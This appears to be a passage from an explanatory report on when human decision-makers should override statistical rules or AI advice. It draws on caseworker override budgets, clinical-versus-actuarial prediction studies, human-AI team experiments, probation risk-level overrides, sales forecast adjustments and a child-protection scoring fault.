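If she used the override the first time it offered a gain, she would expect 0.5 from the first period. Half the time the first period would offer no gain, and she would still have the override for the second, which adds 0.25, for a total of 0.75. With three periods left, the threshold would be about 0.80 if she had one override and 0.20 if she had two.

The value of waiting depends on how the gains are distributed, even if their average stays the same. All three distributions in the table below have a mean of 1, so the threshold is 0.5 for each. In the last row, most gains are small but one in ten is very large, which is a crude approximation of a heavy tail.

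| Size of a gain, when one exists | Chance of overriding in period 1 | Gain from using the first chance | Gain from the threshold rule | Gain with perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Exponential | 30% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 nine times in ten, otherwise 9.1 | 5% | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Saving an override for later helps only if some overrides would bring larger gains than others. When a few gains are enormous, a caseworker who uses an override on an ordinary case may have none left when a family is in real danger.

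Pokharel and colleagues prove that the chance of overriding at each point depends on the shape of the distribution of gains, not its scale. If every gain became 100 times larger, the value of saving an override would also become 100 times larger, so the caseworker would act exactly as before. They also simulated 20 periods with five overrides. With a heavy-tailed distribution, the caseworker used most of her overrides near the end, while with a thin-tailed one she spread them almost evenly. The differences between less extreme distributions are modest. In the two-period case, moving from a lighter to a heavier tail within one common family of distributions lowered the chance of an early override from 33 to 28 per cent.

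Software that advises caseworkers usually flags the cases that deserve attention. Pokharel and colleagues suggest that it should also show what an override would be worth later, which a caseworker can't easily work out from the case in front of her.

### Homeless services in St. Louis

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households either in emergency shelters or in transitional housing, which offered more support and was scarcer. The caseworkers had no written formula to override, so the researchers reconstructed their usual practice with a short decision tree that predicted placements from 34 facts about a household. The researchers counted a placement as an override if it differed from the prediction, and about 21 per cent of placements did.

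Caseworkers' overrides varied with the number of places available. When 4.4 more households than usual (one standard deviation) had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that caseworkers would hold back a transitional place the tree had recommended were 19 per cent lower. The odds that they would upgrade a household from a shelter were 10 per cent higher, though the evidence for this was weaker. Departures from shelters had the opposite effects. These results fit the model if a vacancy makes an override easier, but almost any account of discretion under scarcity predicts them too, and Pokharel and colleagues treat them only as a consistency check.

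The timing of overrides is more ambiguous. The odds of an override were 24 per cent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and 41 per cent lower in December than in October, when the federal fiscal year starts. This is consistent with the model, which predicts early use of overrides when gains are thin-tailed. However, the Monday increase could also have arisen because households that had waited over the weekend were in worse shape and more of them needed unusual placements. If caseworkers were rationing overrides over the year, they might have responded more strongly to the remaining supply of places as the year went on. Pokharel and colleagues looked for this but found no sign of it, so they present the calendar pattern only as a description.

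The reconstructed rule is a weaker point, because some of the overrides may just be the tree's mistakes. A more flexible model predicted shelter placements much better, with an AUC of 0.94 against 0.76 for the tree. Pokharel and colleagues take this as evidence that departures from the tree were systematic, not noise. It could equally mean that caseworkers followed a routine too complicated for a short tree, in which case many of the "overrides" were ordinary practice. But the main results hardly changed with simpler or more detailed trees, and even the flexible model left about 19 per cent of placements unexplained.

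The caseworkers' upgrades look like informed choices on average, although this rests on estimated benefits. The households they upgraded had larger estimated benefits from the move than nearly all random groups of the same size drawn from households the tree had assigned to shelters. The households they moved down to a shelter did not differ reliably from random groups on this measure.

### When the person misjudges the gain

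The budget model assumes that the caseworker correctly judges how much each override would gain. But *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) notes, in its discussion of college advising, that studies have found people often misjudge when to override an algorithm, even when they have information it lacks. If the caseworker saves her overrides for the cases where the gain looks largest to her, she will tend to choose those where she most overestimates it.

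Waiting for a large apparent gain can then make things worse. Suppose that, in the last row of the table of gains, the small gains are real but nine out of ten apparent gains of 9.1 are false, and overriding in those cases produces a loss of 1. Using the override at the first chance now yields 0.068 on average, while waiting yields 0.044. Pokharel and colleagues expect that a threshold could still work if the caseworker applied it to the gain she should expect given what she sees, but they leave the details to future work. She would also have to know how reliable her impressions are.

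The model also takes the number of overrides as given. If the caseworker never made mistakes and her overrides had no other drawback, a limit could only do harm. Mistakes are one reason to impose a limit. In 1,000 files at q = 0.02, with b = c = 1, the admissions director loses 37 if he overrides as often as he likes. If the university allows him only four overrides and he uses them on the first four files that arouse his usual level of suspicion, he loses about 2.4, because only a fifth of those overrides are correct. If he saves them for files that pass the stricter cut-off of 3.0, he gains about 1.4.

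The same limit would be a serious mistake if the rule began to fail in a fifth of cases. The director would then gain 80 per 1,000 files without a limit, but at most four with four overrides. A university that sets the limit while its rule is working well therefore needs a quick way to raise it, and a director may have used all his overrides by the time he becomes the first to notice that the rule is failing.

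## Laboratory experiments and head-to-head comparisons

Those examples assumed the admissions director's skill at choosing exceptions. To find out how good people really are, psychologists began with an easier comparison, in which an expert and a rule independently predict the same cases.

### Experts against formulas

In the autumn of 1939, counsellors at the University of Minnesota predicted the first-term grades of 162 new students. A clerk predicted the same grades by putting two numbers, high-school rank and an aptitude test score, into an equation fitted to earlier students. The counsellors had both numbers as well as other test results, an eight-page form about each student and an interview. According to *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the clerk's predictions correlated with the men's grades at 0.45 and the counsellors' at 0.35. For the women, the figures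 were 0.70 and 0.69.

In his book, Meehl treats this result as a draw. Grove and Meehl (1996) call the difference for men significant in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. With only 73 men, though, a draw seems the safer reading. Even a draw is surprising, because the counsellors knew everything the clerk knew and much more.

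The gap was much wider in a 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia, which Grove and Meehl also describe. A scale combined 30 ratings from patients' histories and psychiatric examinations, some highly interpretive, using weights the researcher had set by judgement. Calculated from the published figures, the scale was correct for about 81 per cent of all 343 patients and the hospital's psychiatrists for about 45 per cent. Staff also judged each patient's outcome, and if this biased the comparison, it probably favoured the psychiatrists.

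Only one of the 16 to 20 comparisons between clinicians and formulas in Meehl's 1954 review favoured the clinicians, and Grove and Meehl later rescored it as a tie because its statistical test had exaggerated the difference. But the evidence was narrow, because nearly all the studies were about predicting reoffending, recovery from psychosis or success in training. Meehl also warned that little was known about the skill of many clinicians, and that researchers had tested some formulas on the same cases they had used to fit them.

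### Formulas with crude weights

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) showed that a formula can predict better than human judges even when its weights have not been fitted to data. Dawes put psychology graduate students' entrance test scores, college grades and the selectivity of their colleges on the same scale and added them with equal weights. For students at the University of Oregon, the sum correlated at 0.48 with teachers' later ratings, while the admissions committee's own ratings correlated at 0.19. An equation with fitted weights reached only 0.38 on new students. Fitted weights pick up noise when there are few cases, and Dawes recommends at least 15 or 20 cases for each factor in the formula.

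Exact weights often matter surprisingly little if they have the right sign. Let X and Y be uncorrelated facts about people, each with variance 1. The sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y both have variance 1 + 4 = 5, and their covariance is 2 + 2 = 4, so they correlate at 4/5 = 0.8. Despite their different weights, the two sums rank people in much the same order. Dawes and a colleague also tried random weights, fixing only their signs.

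| What the judges predicted | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades, judges at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Graduate grades, judges at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Teachers' ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values of ellipses, set by a formula | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | Not reported |

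The admissions committee's correlation of 0.19 is weaker evidence of poor judgment than it seems. Teachers rated only students whom the committee had admitted, and those students' committee ratings probably varied little. Selection lowered the noisy exam's correlation from 0.71 to about 0.25 for the same reason. The committee's figure is also based on only 23 of the 111 students. But equal weights also predicted better than the judges in the other rows, who had not selected the people they rated.

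Dawes also describes 43 bank loan officers who tried to pick out the 30 firms among 60 that would go bankrupt within three years. On average, they classified about 44 firms correctly, whereas using only the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities classified 48 correctly. Only nine officers did better than the ratio. Dawes seems to have chosen the ratio after the results were known, so some of its success may be due to luck.

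### The tally of 136 studies

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled the research on predictions about health and behaviour. On average, the rules were about 10 per cent more accurate than the clinicians. Grove and Meehl's earlier summary of the same project covers 136 studies with 617 comparisons. They counted a study as favouring one side only if the gap was at least as large as the one between 50 and 60 per cent correct. By this standard, 64 studies favoured the rule, eight favoured the clinician and 64 were about equal. The clinician had more information than the rule in most of the studies and never had less. The clinicians' training and experience made little or no difference to the results.

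The eight exceptions had no obvious feature in common. Grove and Meehl attribute them to chance and to the clinicians' extra information. This is plausible, but without repeat studies nobody can rule out that one or two came from a field where clinicians really are better.

Grove and Meehl had to exclude some comparisons in which clinicians could decline to predict while the rule had to predict every case. Burgess's parole study shows why. *Notes on Meehl* quotes figures in which two prison psychiatrists' predictions of success were correct 85 and 80 per cent of the time, against 76 per cent for Burgess's score. Their predictions of failure were correct only 30 and 51 per cent of the time, against 69 per cent for the score. But the psychiatrists also put an unknown number of men in a "doubtful" category, and those may have been the hardest to predict.

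Excluding such comparisons makes the contest fair but its result less relevant to overrides. A board member with discretion can leave doubtful cases to the score and override it only when she feels sure. A contest in which she must predict every case cannot show how well she chooses when to override.

### Scoring by averages

Recht has a short proof for his claim that keeping score by averages decides the contest in advance. Suppose a group of men have identical records, and a share q of them reoffend. A forecaster who has only the records must give them all the same probability of reoffending, p. If the penalty is the squared difference between p and the outcome, counting reoffending as 1 and staying out of trouble as 0, the average penalty is

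q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

The average penalty is lowest when p = q. If three men in ten reoffend, a forecast of 30 per cent for each has an average penalty of 0.21, while a forecast that none will reoffend has a penalty of 0.30. The best forecast is therefore the group's rate, which a statistician can estimate from earlier cases as long as the future resembles the past. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", because the choice of score determines the best method.

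The proof is sound, but it explains less of the evidence than Recht suggests. It concerns the best possible rule for a given set of facts. Dawes's equal weights were not the best possible rule, and his random weights certainly weren't, yet both did at least as well as the judges. The proof also assumes that the expert and the rule have the same facts. A counsellor who interviews two students with identical test scores could learn how they differ, and so could in principle beat any formula that uses only the scores. The Minnesota counsellors had this opportunity and still did no better than the clerk.

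Recht is more persuasive when he points out that doctors and judges often consider benefits that no study records. For example, a parole board might release a dying man so that he can be with his family, but a study that counts only rearrests would not count this as a benefit. Recht still regards Meehl's finding as one of the most robust in social science. He limits it to questions where people agree on the outcome that matters and conditions are fairly stable, but many decisions about parole, admissions and treatment fit that description at least partly.

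### People who see the rule's answer

In most organisations, the person who decides has already seen the rule's answer. Meehl's book includes an early study of this arrangement, in which 14 counsellors predicted the grades of 543 students. Counsellors who knew an equation's prediction tended to be less accurate than the equation, though the evidence for this was borderline. Those who predicted poorly by themselves did as well as the good ones once they could use the table of predictions, but they might have done better still by copying it.

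Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found the same pattern in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The analysis covers 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. A negative value means the combination did worse.

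| Result for people and AI together | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, in creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Same, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

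In decision tasks, participants chose from a fixed list of options, as someone does when overriding a rule. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as text or a picture. The average effect for creation tasks was positive, but it came from only 34 effect sizes, so it could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was still statistically significant.

The first figure in the table is probably somewhat too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies in which AI helped people were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the person or the AI alone, but that comparison may slightly understate how well the combination does. Even if people and AI are equally good at a task, one will score higher by chance in a small experiment, and the combination is then compared with that inflated score.

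The results also varied widely, and sampling error accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in the main comparison, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular workplace. Showing people an explanation of the AI's advice, or the AI's confidence level, made no significant difference on average.

### Fake reviews and birds

One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks, such as judging whether hotel reviews were fake and classifying pictures of birds, with an AI that was equally accurate in each. The last column below, calculated for this report, gives the accuracy of someone who always knew whether to trust the AI or their own first answer, assuming that their errors and the AI's were independent.

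| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together | Perfect choice between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
| Birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |

With the hotel reviews, the AI's advice raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but always accepting it would have added another four. In every 100 reviews, people wrongly overrode the AI four more times than they correctly overrode it. For example, they might have corrected five of its 27 errors and changed nine of its 73 right answers to wrong ones. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, overriding helps here only when people are at least 2.7 times (73/27) as likely to depart from the AI when it is wrong as when it is right, and the participants fell short of that ratio.

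Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust it. The figures are compatible with this but do not prove it. Overriding the AI in every disagreement would have lowered accuracy from the AI's 73 per cent to the participants' own 55, so overriding it in a random share s of disagreements would have given 73 − 18s per cent. This equals the 69 per cent they achieved when s is about 22 per cent. If they overrode the AI more often than that, they chose when to do so better than at random, and their mistake was to override too often. If they overrode it less often, they chose worse than at random.

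The bird results are clearer. Choosing at random would have given an accuracy of 73 to 81 per cent. Participants reached 90 per cent, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors and changed few of its right answers to wrong ones.

Another reason for the split between −0.54 and 0.46 is that people had the final say in more than 95 per cent of the systems. Someone who is already better than the AI needs only a little useful advice to beat both the AI and their own unaided performance, while someone who is much worse must first close the whole gap with the AI. People improved more on their unaided performance in experiments where the AI was better (g = 0.74), even though they ended up behind the AI.

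### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias means accepting a machine's advice when it is wrong. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Participants with the aid missed events when it failed to alert them, and some followed its wrong recommendations even though accurate instruments contradicted them. Participants without the aid did better at the monitoring task.

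Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject good advice from an algorithm, especially after seeing it make a mistake. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey studied it in 2015. Participants chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's, often their own. In one task, the model and the person used business students' applications to predict how well the students would do. Participants who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. They also lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

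Dawes had seen something similar at a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor, which gave up a formula for distinguishing neurosis from psychosis on the grounds that it made obvious errors. He knew of no clinician who had outperformed the formula. If the errors were obvious, the staff could have kept the formula and overridden it in those cases. Some of the errors may also have been obvious only to people who disagreed with the formula.

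In the earlier inequality for when an override is worthwhile, automation bias lowers h, the share of the rule's errors that a person corrects. Algorithm aversion raises f, the share of the rule's right answers that the person changes to wrong ones. The overall rate of agreement with the rule cannot distinguish these two effects. If a rule is wrong in 10 of 100 cases and a clerk overrides it 10 times, he may have corrected all 10 errors, or he may have corrected none and overridden 10 right answers.

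A review of risk scores in criminal courts by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, describes two experiments. In one, participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. People have no reason to change a prediction that the advice supports, so the low rate does not necessarily show aversion to algorithms. In the other, people who received advice predicted more accurately than people who did not, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm.

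### Permission for small changes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported a possible remedy for algorithm aversion in 2018. Participants forecast school pupils' standardised test results and could choose to rely on a model they knew was imperfect. They were considerably more likely to choose it if they could adjust its forecasts, and their own forecasts were more accurate as a result. Letting them move a forecast by only a few points worked about as well as letting them move it further, so they seem to have wanted some control rather than a lot of it.

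Such permission can be worthwhile even if every adjustment makes the forecast worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's forecasts miss by 10 points on average and people's by 14, and that half the staff use the model when they can't change its answers. The average miss is then 12. If permission to adjust raises the model's use to three quarters, and adjustments add a points to its average miss, the new average is

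0.75 × (10 + a) + 0.25 × 14 = 11 + 0.75a.

This is an improvement whenever a is below about 1.3. A manager who limits adjustments to one point is certain to gain, because nobody can then worsen a forecast by more than one point.

Letting people adjust a forecast within limits is most useful where they are free to ignore the rule altogether. It is little help in a broken-leg case, which calls for a very large change to the forecast, because a limit tight enough to make foolish adjustments harmless also blocks the best-justified overrides.

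### From the laboratory to a parole board

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that much of the research comparing people with risk scores recruited lay people online and showed them a short description with the same facts the algorithm used. These participants therefore had no information that the algorithm lacked, and having such information is the main reason for letting a judge override a score. But they also faced none of a judge's distractions, such as a defendant's manner or a long, unsystematic report, so they may have predicted better than they would have in a courtroom. It is hard to know which effect is larger.

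Experiments can also overstate how well people predict by giving them immediate feedback, which a parole board doesn't get. In an experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, lay participants did relatively well against a commercial risk score, but they learned after each prediction whether it was right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that people did considerably worse in studies without immediate feedback.

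Most experiments also measure only accuracy, so they count every error equally. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that involving people in medical or bail decisions may be worthwhile even if it lowers average accuracy, provided that they prevent rare and very serious errors. This is the case where b is much larger than c in the earlier inequality.

Conditions also seldom change midway through these experiments, so they are weak evidence about whether people would notice that a rule had begun to fail. Researchers could test this quite easily by raising a rule's error rate without warning from 2 to 20 per cent and showing participants the outcome of each case at once. A participant who reports a problem after three errors in 20 cases would do so in 79 per cent of sets of 20 cases at the higher rate, and in less than 1 per cent at the lower one. A parole board that waits three years for each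 outcome could use the same test, but it might decide hundreds of further cases with the failing rule before it had seen 20 results.

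## Observational records of overrides in working systems

Organisations that use a rule every day often record what it recommended, what the staff decided and what happened afterwards. These records show trained people deciding real cases, often with information that the rule lacks. But researchers can't control which cases the staff override, and an override may itself change the outcome. How well people seem to choose which cases to override varies a good deal across records from criminal supervision, sales forecasting and child protection.

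### Risk levels in US federal supervision

Many people convicted of US federal crimes are supervised by a probation officer, after prison or instead of it. The officer uses a tool called the Post Conviction Risk Assessment to score each person on 15 items, covering matters such as criminal record, work and drug use. The total puts the person in one of four risk levels (low, low/moderate, moderate or high), which guides how closely the officer supervises them. Officers who think the score is misleading can choose another level. Official policy is that these overrides should be rare, and a supervisor has to approve each one.

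Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, followed 259,571 people for two years after their first assessment. Officers had overridden the assessed risk level for 10.6 per cent of them, nearly always raising it. For 5.1 per cent, the override was discretionary, and the officer had to justify it in writing. The other overrides were made under standing policies, mostly the one for people convicted of sexual offences (4.8 per cent). The remaining policies covered severe mental illness, persistent violence and young people with long records.

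The sexual-offence policy worked almost like a second rule. It recommended the highest level while officers looked into the case, and 93 per cent of the people overridden under it were placed at that level, whatever their score. These overrides are therefore weak evidence of how well officers judge individual cases.

Cohen and colleagues compared the original and the adjusted levels by their AUC, the measure that researchers used for the sepsis alarm. Here it compares people who were rearrested with people who were not, and ties count as half. Suppose two people who were rearrested had levels 3 and 2, and two who were not had levels 2 and 1. Of the four possible pairs, three are in the right order and one is a tie, so the AUC is 3.5/4, or 0.875. These are the figures for the people whom officers overrode:

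| Type of override | People | AUC of original level | AUC of adjusted level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual-offence policy | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policies | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The drop to 0.51 was almost inevitable once nearly everyone had been put in the same level. The published counts imply that almost nine-tenths of the pairs became ties, so the AUC could not have exceeded about 0.56 even if every other pair had been in the right order. Officers' discretionary overrides did much less damage, making a mediocre ranking slightly worse.

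However, an AUC calculated only among overridden people may not show whether the overrides corrected their risk levels. If officers moved a group of people scored as low-risk up one level, the order within the group would stay the same and so would its AUC, even if every one of them was more dangerous than the score implied. To test whether they were more dangerous, we need to compare them with people who had the same original level and stayed there.

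### Closer supervision and rearrest

Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten made this comparison earlier in *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, using 58,524 assessments from 2012 and 2013. The larger study also covers those years, so the two studies are not independent. The table compares people who stayed at their original risk level with people whom officers moved to the highest level.

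| Original level | Rearrested within a year: stayed | Rearrested within a year: moved to high | Monthly contacts: stayed | Monthly contacts: moved to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 4.2% | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Low/moderate | 10.9% | 10.8% | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Moderate | 21.0% | 21.0% | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| High | 32.0% | Not applicable | 3.3 | Not applicable |

People moved to a higher risk level were rearrested at the same rates as others at their original level, which suggests that the officers and the policies had added no predictive information to the score. But the people moved up also had more contact with officers and received more treatment. Among low-risk people, 55 per cent of those with an override received treatment under a probation office contract, compared with 10 per cent of those without an override. If supervision and treatment prevent crime, the officers may have correctly identified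 a higher risk and then reduced it.

Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation in their 2020 paper because the overall rearrest rate was 15.0 per cent under both the original and the adjusted levels. The match can't settle the question, since both rates cover the same people and would be equal whatever effect supervision had.

If the low-risk people moved to the top level had really been as dangerous as others at that level, supervision would have had to cut their rearrest rate from about 32 per cent to 4, which is hard to believe. A smaller effect is quite possible. If their true risk was 6 per cent and closer supervision prevented a third of the rearrests, the table would still show 4 per cent. Closer supervision could also raise the figure by exposing offences that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

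Some smaller overrides allow a cleaner comparison because they changed supervision less. Officers moved 928 people from low to low/moderate, mostly at their own discretion, and contacts rose only from 1.1 to 1.6 a month. The rearrest rate in this group was 3.6 per cent, slightly below the rate for people who stayed at low. Such a small increase in supervision is unlikely to have cancelled out a real difference in risk, so officers probably had little useful private information about most of these people.

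### What the officers wrote down

The officers' written reasons support the same conclusion. The most common reason was drug or alcohol abuse, which officers cited in a quarter of the discretionary overrides that Cohen and colleagues could classify. The tool already scores both that and criminal record, another frequent reason. More than half of the reasons concerned something already in the score, so the officers were counting it twice. They may have thought the tool gave these factors too little weight, but that is a reason to test new weights on everyone's data.

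Other reasons for overrides had little to do with risk. Officers raised some people's levels because a court had ordered electronic monitoring, which takes a lot of an officer's time. This may be a sensible way to record a heavy workload, and it would be unfair to count it as a failed prediction, but it makes the levels harder to interpret as a measure of danger.

Officers rarely used overrides to lower someone's risk level, but they may have been better at these than at upward overrides. They moved 175 people down into the lowest level, and 9.7 per cent of them were rearrested within two years. Among all those who started at low/moderate and received a discretionary override, nearly always upward, 20.6 per cent were rearrested. All 175 had started at low/moderate or above, so the officers seem to have picked out people who were safer than their scores implied. The numbers are small, though,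 and lighter supervision may have left some offences undetected.

Cohen and colleagues nevertheless recommend using overrides sparingly rather than banning them. Officers who could not change a level openly might change the answers to the 15 items to get the total they wanted, or ignore the level in practice. Developers of such tools have suggested limiting overrides to 10 per cent of assessments, or even 2 to 3 per cent, but Cohen and colleagues knew of no study that had worked out the best rate.

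### Ontario and other places

Officers in Ontario use a similar tool, the Level of Service Inventory–Ontario Revision. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (2021) covers 40,539 people there. Officers overrode the tool in 15.4 per cent of cases, and 94.1 per cent of those overrides raised the person's risk level. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones.

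*An Examination of the Professional Override in the Level of Service Inventory* (2014), an earlier master's thesis on the same number of people in Ontario, reports results by type of offence. Among people convicted of non-violent offences, the overrides made no significant difference to prediction. Among those convicted of violent or sexual offences, they made the risk levels significantly worse at predicting reoffending in general but slightly better at predicting sexual reoffending, though that improvement may be due to chance. But if officers raise a level because they fear a new sexual offence, counting all rearrests is a poor test of their judgement, since most rearrests will be for something else.

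Excessive caution may explain why officers in the federal system and Ontario nearly always move people to a higher level, but it does not fully explain why overrides fail to improve prediction. The review of earlier research by Cohen and colleagues includes a Canadian study of 3,646 people in which officers lowered 144 levels and raised only 93, yet the AUC still fell among the people whose levels they changed. In an Ohio study of 11,008 young people, the loss of accuracy was small enough to be due to chance.

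### Changes to sales forecasts

Manufacturers and shops forecast the demand for each product to decide how much to make or order. Software usually projects past sales forward, and staff then adjust the result if they have information the software lacks, such as the date of a promotion. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with actual sales. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones, and were more often in the wrong direction.

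The number of overrides was much smaller than the number of forecasts. An earlier version of the study, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, gives the breakdown:

| Company | Forecasts | Share changed by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | 5,165 | 63% |
| Food | 2,360 | 92% |
| Household products | 2,803 | 61% |
| Retailer, first product group | 12,400 | 14% |
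| Retailer, second product group | 43,340 | 8% |

Altogether, staff changed about 12,500 forecasts. More than half of these came from the three manufacturers, where the changes helped, although those companies supplied fewer than one in six of all the forecasts.

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, suggest why the size of a change matters. A forecaster who makes a large change will look foolish if it goes wrong, so she needs a good reason, such as a big order she knows is coming. This is close to a broken-leg case. Forecasters often seemed to make small changes to show that they were doing their job. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings tend to change more of the forecasts they consider early on, before they get tired. If so, whether a forecast gets changed depends partly on its place on the agenda.

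At the three manufacturers, the changes reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that if the companies had allowed only downward changes, the error would have fallen by more than 20 points. They blame optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage.

That calculation probably exaggerates the difference, because percentage errors favour low forecasts. Suppose a product is equally likely to sell 50 or 150 units. A forecast of 100 is right on average, but it misses by 100 per cent of actual sales if 50 units sell and 33 per cent if 150 do, an average of 67 per cent. A forecast of 75 misses by 50 per cent either way. Someone who cut every such forecast by a quarter would therefore seem to improve it without knowing anything about the product. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, conclude that many existing error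 measures are generally unsuited to judging such changes.

More than a third of the manufacturers' upward changes were in the wrong direction, but up to two-thirds were in the right direction, so forecasters probably knew something about when sales would rise. A change in the right direction still increases the error if it is more than twice as large as it should be. If the software forecasts 600 units and sales turn out to be 620, raising the forecast to 650 increases the error from 20 to 30. The manufacturers' upward changes averaged 57 per cent of the software's forecast, and their downward changes 22 per cent.

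The retailer's upward changes raised the average error from 32 to 65 per cent, but its forecasters were often estimating how much stock would be enough in all but the busiest weeks, which is meant to be higher than expected sales. They still called the result a forecast, and they had never worked out how often it was acceptable for the shops to run out. Like the officers who raised a person's level because of the workload, they were using the override for something the rule was not designed to estimate.

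The later evidence is less favourable to forecasters. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that changes typically improved the forecasts for only just over half of the products. Downward changes, particularly large ones, usually helped, while upward changes were again more likely to do harm. They found only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of relevant information the software lacked. In a talk about the same data, *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, Fildes and Goodwin (2024) mention that a large error in the previous forecast can prompt a change.

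A statistical correction for bias, applied after people had changed the forecasts, improved them. Such a correction can keep what a forecaster knows about the direction of sales while reducing a habitual exaggeration. It needs a record of past changes and results, so it would be risky for an event unlike anything in that record.

### Wrong scores on a child-protection hotline

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave staff on its child-protection hotline a tool that scores risk. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. The tool searches public records on the family and shows a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home is high enough, the tool also labels the investigation "mandatory", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline to investigate.

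For some time, a software fault made the tool show wrong scores in some cases by returning zeros for values that were not zero. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and the decisions they had made in 11,802 cases.

Ordinary records can't show whether people notice a rule's errors, because nobody knows which recommendations were errors. The fault came close to an experiment that no one could ethically have run on purpose, because two families could have the same score on the screen even though it was correct for one and much too low for the other. Workers who relied only on the screen would have investigated both kinds of family equally often. If they investigated the second kind more, they must have been using other information about the risk.

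Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low and about 30 per cent of the rest. Whatever score the screen showed, workers were about equally likely to investigate cases that should have had the mandatory label, even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

The tool influenced which families the workers investigated. They investigated about 45 per cent of cases both before and after it arrived, but the share rose from 58 to 71 per cent among cases that deserved the mandatory label. They also followed the score more closely when it was right than when it was wrong.

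Workers were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They declined to investigate 34 per cent of all cases with a mandatory label on the screen, and 43 per cent of those in which the label was wrong. If a fifth of the labels were wrong, for example, they would have declined about 32 per cent of the correctly labelled cases, and h/f would be only about 1.3. Refusals of correctly labelled cases were not necessarily mistakes, because the score covers only one of the things a worker has to consider. A case might already have had a recent investigation, for instance. But below the highest scores, workers showed little sign of correcting for a score that was too high.

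De-Arteaga and colleagues treat the tool's corrected score as the right answer. Their results therefore show that workers could recover what the score should have been, but this doesn't establish that they knew which children were in danger. The study does include some evidence about actual danger. Among investigated cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose scores were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15 per cent of the others. Because of selective labels, nobody knows what an investigator would have found in the cases that workers turned down.

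The workers also had the unusual advantage of having learned to judge cases before the score existed, and they could still look up the facts that the tool had misread in the county's records. Newer staff who have always had a score might check less. A distribution shift would also be harder to deal with, because the records would be accurate but their meaning would have changed.

The workers also seem to have corrected many cases without realising that the software was faulty. The tool did not display the facts it had used, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have discovered the fault if it had. A worker who reads a family's file and decides to investigate despite a low score may assume that this family is an exception. To see that the tool is failing, someone has to notice that such exceptions have become common, which is hard for a worker who sees only her own calls.

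### Why the records differ

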